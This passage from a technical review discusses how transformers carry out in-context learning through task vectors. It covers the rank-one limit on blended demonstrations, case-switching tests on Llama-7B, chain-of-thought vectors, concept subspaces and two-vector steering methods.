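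The results above seem to link task vectors to retrieval and induction heads to learning, but a task vector can also support learning. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network that could only average pairs and decode the average, with no way to form an induction head. When it trained on enough different chains, and φ had about 100 numbers or more, it predicted new chains as well as the induction head does. A chain with ten symbols has 100 transition probabilities, so φ had room for the statistics themselves. With few chains, the same network memorised even when φ was large enough. So the finding by Yin and Steinhardt that function-vector heads matter much more than induction heads does not by itself show that large models mostly retrieve.

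A task vector can encode either an inference about which known task is present or an estimate of a task the model has never seen. Researchers cannot distinguish the two by patching alone, because both make the model do the task. They also need to examine what the vector encodes, or test whether task vectors still work when the task was certainly absent from training.

### Knowing the facts but not the task

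In the dice and Markov experiments, the new tasks used the same format as the old ones. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, changed the format and kept the facts the same. Their example prompt pairs Niagara Falls with Canada and the Colosseum with Italy, then gives "Parthenon". To answer "Greece", a model must know where the Parthenon is and infer that the pairs are about countries, not building dates.

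One study trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial encyclopedia with 256 subjects and eight types of attribute, where each entry gave several facts about one subject. Each attribute followed 80 filler tokens whose patterns indicated its type, much as "was built in" signals a date. The model learned these facts well, but its accuracy was close to zero on prompts that contained only subject-attribute pairs, without filler.

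Vasudeva and colleagues then trained the model further on pairs that covered only half of the subjects. The model then also answered correctly for the other half, which it had never seen in this format. Further training on sequences with one to five filler tokens also worked, even though the test prompts had none. The further training also led the model to form compact vectors for the type of attribute, and these vectors became more distinct as the prompt included more pairs.

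The researchers propose that the first round of training stores the facts and the second teaches the model a new way to reach them. Each reading fits part of this result. The model could not use the facts until it learned to respond to a new kind of prompt, as Chollet's comparison with a database would suggest. But once it had learned to infer the type of attribute from examples, it could do so for subjects outside the second round, so the skill was not a list of stored answers.

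However, the generalisation is narrow, because the further training included all eight types of attribute and only the subjects were new. The experiment does not show whether the model could have inferred a ninth type that had never appeared in pairs during training.

The experiment with the artificial encyclopedia also cannot show that large models need fine-tuning for this. GPT-J can name a country's capital from example pairs in its prompt, although its developers trained it only on ordinary text. The artificial encyclopedia always described one subject at a time, while real web pages contain tables and lists that pair many countries with their capitals. A large model may learn the skill from these during ordinary training.

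### Do the results carry over to large models?

These experiments show that one small network can both retrieve trained tasks and learn new ones. Several features of the small models make it risky to assume that large language models divide the work the same way.

The most important question is what counts as new. The models had not seen the test dice, but they had trained entirely on this kind of task, with many other dice drawn in the same way, so they only had to estimate new numbers. As in the line-fitting experiments, the network may simply have stored one general program, in this case "count the rolls". People who ask whether a model can handle a new task usually mean something more demanding, such as a new kind of rule or a combination of skills that the model has never had to combine.

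The researchers also have a complete list of the artificial tasks and know how often each occurs, so they can compute the exact belief that a perfect retriever would have. Tasks in ordinary text have no fixed boundaries. "Give the opposite" overlaps with "give a contrasting word", and nobody can say how many examples of either a model has read. The threshold for switching to learning depends on the amount of data per task, as well as on the width of the model and the length of training, so no figure like 94 or 7,000 can apply to a model such as Llama 3.

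A large model may retrieve common tasks and learn rare ones. That would fit both sets of experiments, but large models also have far more room to memorise, and small models with more room needed more training tasks before they switched from retrieving to learning. The same model might also retrieve one part of a task and learn another, for example by recalling French vocabulary while working out an unusual output format from the demonstrations.

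Results from small models can at least suggest an experiment to run on large ones. If a large model uses separate directions for the two modes, removing the plane it uses for familiar word tasks should ruin its performance on antonyms and translation but barely affect an invented task. The invented task would need a rule that could not have been in the training data, and the model would have to perform it well from demonstrations before the plane is removed.

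## Tasks that a single vector cannot carry

A theory of in-context learning built on task vectors covers only the tasks that a vector can carry. In the exceptions seen so far, vectors recovered little of a model's ability to count colours in a list or find the scope of a negation, and no compact summary formed for the bracket strings in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. Researchers found these cases by trying tasks one after another. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, by Dong, Jiang and colleagues, instead starts from a guess about what a task vector is and uses it to predict which tasks should fail.

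### One blended demonstration

One hypothesis is that an injected task vector works like a single demonstration blended from those in the original prompt. For "hot → cold, up → down", the vector would act like a made-up pair whose input is a mixture of "hot" and "up" and whose output is the same mixture of "cold" and "down".

The idea comes from simplified transformers that learn rules of the form y = Wx, where x and y are lists of numbers and W is a matrix that the model has to estimate from the examples. A blank token between each input and output plays the part of the arrow. Dong and colleagues prove that training can settle on a solution in which the first layer writes a weighted sum of all the demonstrations into the arrow's state:

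blended input x̄ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

blended output ȳ = β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + … + βₙyₙ

Moving this state into a prompt with only a query gives the model exactly one demonstration, x̄ → ȳ.

The limit follows from what one demonstration can specify. Apart from a constant, a single layer of this kind estimates W as

W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

Each term is a rank-one matrix, so it sends every input to a multiple of a single output. Several demonstrations can add up to a matrix of higher rank, but a blended demonstration gives only the term ȳx̄ᵀ.

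Suppose the task is to swap (1,0) and (0,1), so that each is the right answer for the other. With two separate demonstrations, the estimate is

W′ = (0,1)(1,0)ᵀ + (1,0)(0,1)ᵀ

This matrix correctly swaps the two numbers in any input, and it has rank two. An equal blend has the input (½,½) and the output (½,½), so the estimate is a matrix with ¼ in every entry. That matrix turns both (1,0) and (0,1) into (¼,¼), which is equally close to both answers.

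No choice of weights lets a rank-one matrix send (1,0) to (0,1) and also send (0,1) to (1,0). Any rank-one matrix can be written as abᵀ, which turns an input x into (b · x)a, a multiple of a. To produce both outputs, a would have to point along both (0,1) and (1,0), which is impossible.

If a rank-one matrix maps x to y and y back to x, both are multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c², which must equal 1, so y is either x or −x. The blended demonstration should therefore fail on tasks that must work in both directions, except when the answer is the input itself or its negative.

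### Switching upper and lower case

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction by mixing ordinary tasks with their inverses. For example, the right answer after "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" is "d". They gave Llama-7B ten demonstrations and compared its accuracy with that of a task vector.

| Pair of tasks | Vector, first direction only | Vector, second direction only | Demonstrations, both directions mixed | Vector, both directions mixed |
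|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| English and Spanish | 88% | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Present and past tense | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |

On letter case, the model given the vector usually produced the right letter but not the right case. The two predicted exceptions did better. Accuracy on copying letters was 100% with demonstrations and 98% with the vector, and accuracy on antonyms was 83% with demonstrations and 73% with the vector.

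Only letter case gives a clean contrast between demonstrations and a vector. With demonstrations, the model scored 98% and 99% on the two tense tasks separately but 52% on the mixture, so it mostly failed to learn the two-way task even from examples. The vector's failure on the tense mixture is therefore little evidence that a vector cannot carry it. The "-ing" and plural tasks fall between these two cases.

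The rank-one argument also rules out too much. A matrix that sends every input to multiples of one output could not turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", yet the vector had 91% accuracy on the one-way task. The matrix could not copy two different letters either, because the exception in the proof covers only one pair at a time. So the later layers of Llama-7B must supply the pairs from what they learned in training, and the rank-one matrix is at most a rough description of what the vector adds.

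The explanation for antonyms is doubtful for a similar reason. It works only if the states for "happy" and "sad" are exact negatives, but words with opposite meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, which usually puts their vectors close together. A simpler explanation is that giving the opposite is one familiar task that works in both directions, while changing to upper case and changing to lower case are two tasks.

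On that account, a prompt containing both directions produces a vector about halfway between "upper case" and "lower case". Xiong and colleagues found that averaged vectors split the model's probability between two tasks' answers, and an even split would also give about 50%. The letter-case result fits this explanation and the argument about rank equally well.

The first half of the conjecture, that the vector is a blend, has better support. Dong and colleagues measured how strongly each attention link in real language models affects the model's error. Just before the layer where inserting the vector works best, the last arrow drew on the outputs of all the demonstrations. When they changed one demonstration at a time, the vector shifted by about the amount their theory predicts, with later demonstrations counting for more.

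If rank is the problem, several vectors should help. Dong and colleagues tried this on Llama-13B by keeping a few real demonstrations in the prompt and replacing each arrow's state with a different task vector. The scores below are for the two-way tasks.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | One vector, at the last arrow | A vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
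| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors added 1.3 to 2.1 points, about as much as results varied between trials. On translation and grammar tasks, they sometimes did slightly worse than a single vector. With five vectors, the estimate could reach rank five, so if rank were the only limit, scores should have improved far more.

Tasks with an arbitrary rule may gain more from several vectors than from one. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) studied categorisation tasks, in which a model needs multiple demonstrations to work out the rule. Patching the states at all the demonstrations' answers gave better accuracy on these tasks than patching a single task vector, even one averaged over the whole dataset. On factual tasks, the information started at the answers and merged into a single vector in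 later layers, but on categorisation tasks it never merged.

### Vectors for step-by-step reasoning

Longer tasks put more strain on a single vector, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Vectors*, tried to capture a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), in this form. They ran a model on a question, a worked solution and the answer, and then on the question and answer alone. The vector is the average difference between the two runs at the answer's tokens:

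v = average of [h(with worked solution) − h(without)]

They averaged over up to 3,000 solved problems. For a new problem, they told the model to think step by step and added v at one layer for every token it generated. The model still wrote out its reasoning, and they tested whether the vector improved that reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions, three of them in mathematics.

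| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to think step by step | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| With extracted vector | 58.8% | 55.8% |
| With learned vector | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| With LoRA fine-tuning | 57.9% | 56.0% |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Here it trains at least 10 million, compared with about 4,000 numbers in a vector.

These gains are tiny compared with those on word tasks. The extracted vector's gains are probably also overstated, because Wu and colleagues tested every layer and reported each vector's score at its best one. Averaged over all layers, the extracted vectors did worse than the instruction alone.

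The extracted vectors helped most in early and late layers and did worst in the middle. Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues found the reverse on simple tasks. Wu and colleagues think that the middle layers do the actual reasoning, so their states depend heavily on the particular problem and averaging them captures little. Consistent with this, middle-layer states varied in more independent directions than early or late ones.

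They also moved vectors between layers of the Qwen model, using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The layer 14 vector scored 66.3% at layer 14 and 63.8% at layer 6, where layer 6's own vector scored 78.2%. The layer 6 vector scored 75.3% at layer 14, so the problem is largely what the middle-layer vector contains. But the instruction alone scored 74.6%, so even the layer 6 vector barely helped at layer 14.

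The learned vector starts from the same solved problems. One run of the model, the teacher, reads the question, the worked solution and the answer. Another, the student, reads the question and answer without the solution but has the vector added. Training changes only the vector, to reduce

(difference between the two runs' hidden states at the answer) + ½ · (−log P(correct answer))

An extracted vector is the average difference between the two runs, including leftovers from individual problems. Training adjusts a vector to make the right answer more likely, and it can push the model's states further than the average difference does. The learned vectors worked best in the first few layers, often the first. In middle and late layers they could overfit, pushing the states for different problems together and sharply reducing accuracy, unless Wu and colleagues stopped training early or slowed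 it down.

The small gains may partly reflect how a learned vector affects a model's later layers. Yang and colleagues trained task vectors by gradient descent and found that a vector's effect passes through those layers almost linearly. The layers rotate a vector added early towards directions that favour the relevant labels, and mostly just rescale one added late. If reasoning vectors behave the same way, each has roughly the same effect on every problem. That could make a model more careful but could hardly supply the intermediate results of a particular calculation.

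Other work on reasoning uses several vectors. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) extracted separate vectors for behaviours such as backtracking, estimating uncertainty and testing examples, in smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each vector could make its behaviour more or less common on 50 new tasks, and most pointed in distinct directions. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) switched between vectors during an answer. Its method adds a vector for one category of reasoning at selected tokens, and a small network sets its strength each time.

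Even there, the model didn't need many vectors. When Qwen2.5-14B worked on GSM8K with this help, 65% of the affected tokens received the vector for restating the problem, 35% received the one for comments on the reasoning itself, and no other category reached 1%. A fixed vector may be limited less by the number of directions than by timing, since adding the same vector at every token cannot make the model restate the problem first and check the result later.

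Step-by-step reasoning is common in training data but involves many intermediate results, so it should be a good test of whether unfamiliarity or complexity makes a task hard to compress into a vector. It resists compression, which suggests that complexity is the cause, as the general-computation reading predicts. But the prompt already instructed the model to reason step by step, so the vector had little to add. A fairer test would use a prompt that did not ask for reasoning.

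### A subspace in place of a vector

A single vector may also fail because it keeps too little of the hidden state. Yanaka and Yamamoto found that replacing the whole state worked better on negation scope than adding a function vector. They suggest that replacement can overwrite what earlier layers computed, which addition cannot do.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, asked how much of the state matters. A subspace is a set of directions, and a state's position along them can differ from one prompt to the next. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts with 12 demonstrations of one of 34 factual relations, such as country to capital. For each query they made a clean prompt and one corrupted by, for instance, shuffling the demonstrations' answers. They then chose the directions at layer 30 along which the state varies most closely with the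 target outputs, a subspace of 73 dimensions out of 4,096.

| What they copied from the clean run into the corrupted one | Accuracy | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| The whole state | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| The 73 dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

The clean prompts scored 66.0%. In a further test, Tang and colleagues injected a state from a different relation, changing only the chosen subspace, and the model's answer followed the new relation 58.8% of the time. This fell to 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% with a subspace taken from unrelated relations. So the effect depends on which directions they change, and the size of the change explains it poorly.

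It is less clear that these directions carry the task. The clean and corrupted runs contain the same query, so by layer 30, near the end of the model, the clean state may already hold the answer. Copying a state that contains "Paris" into a corrupted run would restore the right answer even if that state did not encode the task of naming the capital. The patch had almost no effect before layer 15 and a strong one only after layer 21, which makes this more likely, since task vectors usually work best in the middle layers. Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query to rule out this possibility in their experiments.

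The size of the subspace suggests the same thing. The average states of 34 relations can differ along at most 33 directions, so the subspace's 73 directions are more than the model would need just to tell the relations apart. Some of the extra directions may be noise, since the number depends on a cut-off, but some may hold information about particular answers. Tang and colleagues say that their results do not show that the whole mechanism is low-dimensional, and they call for tests on other kinds of task. It would be useful to include a dummy query in those tests.

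*Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (2025) also gives up the single fixed vector per task. It generates a new vector for each query, because a fixed vector does not adjust to the input. This is a reasonable way to improve accuracy, but it moves part of the computation from the language model into whatever produces the vector, as the Linear Task Vector of Kwon and colleagues does.

### Two vectors at the input

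A third proposal is to use two vectors at different places in the prompt. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, add them to the tokens before the first layer, so that every layer can act on them. The readout vector goes on the last token and on the words that introduce the answer, and the context vector goes on the rest of the prompt. They train both vectors by gradient descent on labelled examples.

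Two vectors are used because different tokens need different changes. Suppose pushing the last token in the direction (1,0) would reduce the model's error as much as pushing one context token in the direction (0,1). If the total size of the change is fixed at 1, a single vector shared by both tokens must compromise between the two directions. Two separate vectors reduce the error by about 1.4 times as much, to a first approximation. Ding and colleagues found that, before training, the directions that would best reduce the error for the two groups of tokens were nearly perpendicular on all 18 of Hendel and colleagues' tasks.

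On those tasks, averaged over five models with 2.8 to 12 billion weights, the accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query only | 12.5% |
| Function vector | 48.2% |
| Task vector | 75.8% |
| 15 demonstrations | 90.8% |
| SITE, which edits attention heads in every layer | 91.0% |
| Two trained vectors | 91.5% |

The two vectors match 15 demonstrations, but they were trained on up to 256 labelled examples per task. A single extracted vector already does fairly well on these tasks, and Ding and colleagues did not include the two-way tasks on which Llama-7B's vector failed.

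They also compared their method with a single trained vector spread over all the prompt's tokens. Two vectors scored 43.7 points higher on average where the tokens' preferred directions differed most, and 27.5 points higher where they differed least. This shows that spreading one vector over every token is a poor choice, but not that one vector in a good place would fail, since Hendel and colleagues' single vector at the last token scored 75.8%.

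Ding and colleagues examined what each vector does when Idefics2, a model that reads images as well as text, answers questions about pictures. Without the vectors, the right answer often ranked first among the possible answers, but the model almost never produced it. The readout vector alone got the model to answer. The context vector alone made the right answer rank first more often but rarely changed what the model wrote. They conclude that the vectors mainly bring out answers the model already has. Shuffled demonstrations seemed to help GPT-J in much the same way.

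### Two programs, or a comparison with the examples

Llama-7B switched letter case perfectly when given demonstrations, but the task vector from those demonstrations could not make it switch case. The prompt must therefore supply something the vector lacks.

On the stored-program reading, the model might use the demonstrations to fetch two programs, one for each direction, and choose between them when it sees the query. A vector taken from a different prompt might then point to only one program, or to the midpoint between the two. If it pointed to one, the errors should depend on the query used during extraction, which would be easy to check. A vector from a prompt ending in "d →" would turn every letter into upper case, and one from a prompt ending in "D →" would turn every letter into lower case.

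A model that fetches two programs still has to choose between them. It has to infer from the examples that lowercase becomes uppercase and uppercase becomes lowercase, and then apply that rule. The rule could itself be a stored program, since Python has a function called swapcase that does this, and Llama-7B's training data probably included many examples of it. If so, the program exists but the vector does a poor job of retrieving it.

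On the general-computation reading, the model may not need a summary of the task. For the query "D", it could attend to "B → b" and treat the new letter the same way. Dong and colleagues' analysis of simplified transformers gives this reading some support. When all the demonstrations were present, the blended vectors at the arrows did not improve predictions. They helped only when training deleted tokens at random, because they then served as backup copies of lost examples.

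Language models rely more on the vector in simple tasks. In Hendel and colleagues' conflict test, an inserted vector mostly overrode the demonstrations. Bakalova and colleagues found that attention to the demonstrations' outputs did not favour examples that resembled the query, but they tested one-way tasks, in which every demonstration is equally relevant. Repeating their test on mixed letter case would show whether the model switches to comparing the query with the examples when the task requires it. If accuracy dropped to about half once attention could no longer depend on the query, the model would have to be making that comparison.

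Training a single vector on the mixed task would also help. The rank-one limit applies to blended demonstrations in a linear model, but the later layers of a real model can treat "d" and "D" differently even when the vector is the same. If a trained vector made Llama-7B switch case reliably, the later layers must already contain the routine, and the failure would come from what the arrow's state records. If no vector worked at any layer, that would be evidence that the model needs the examples in its prompt.
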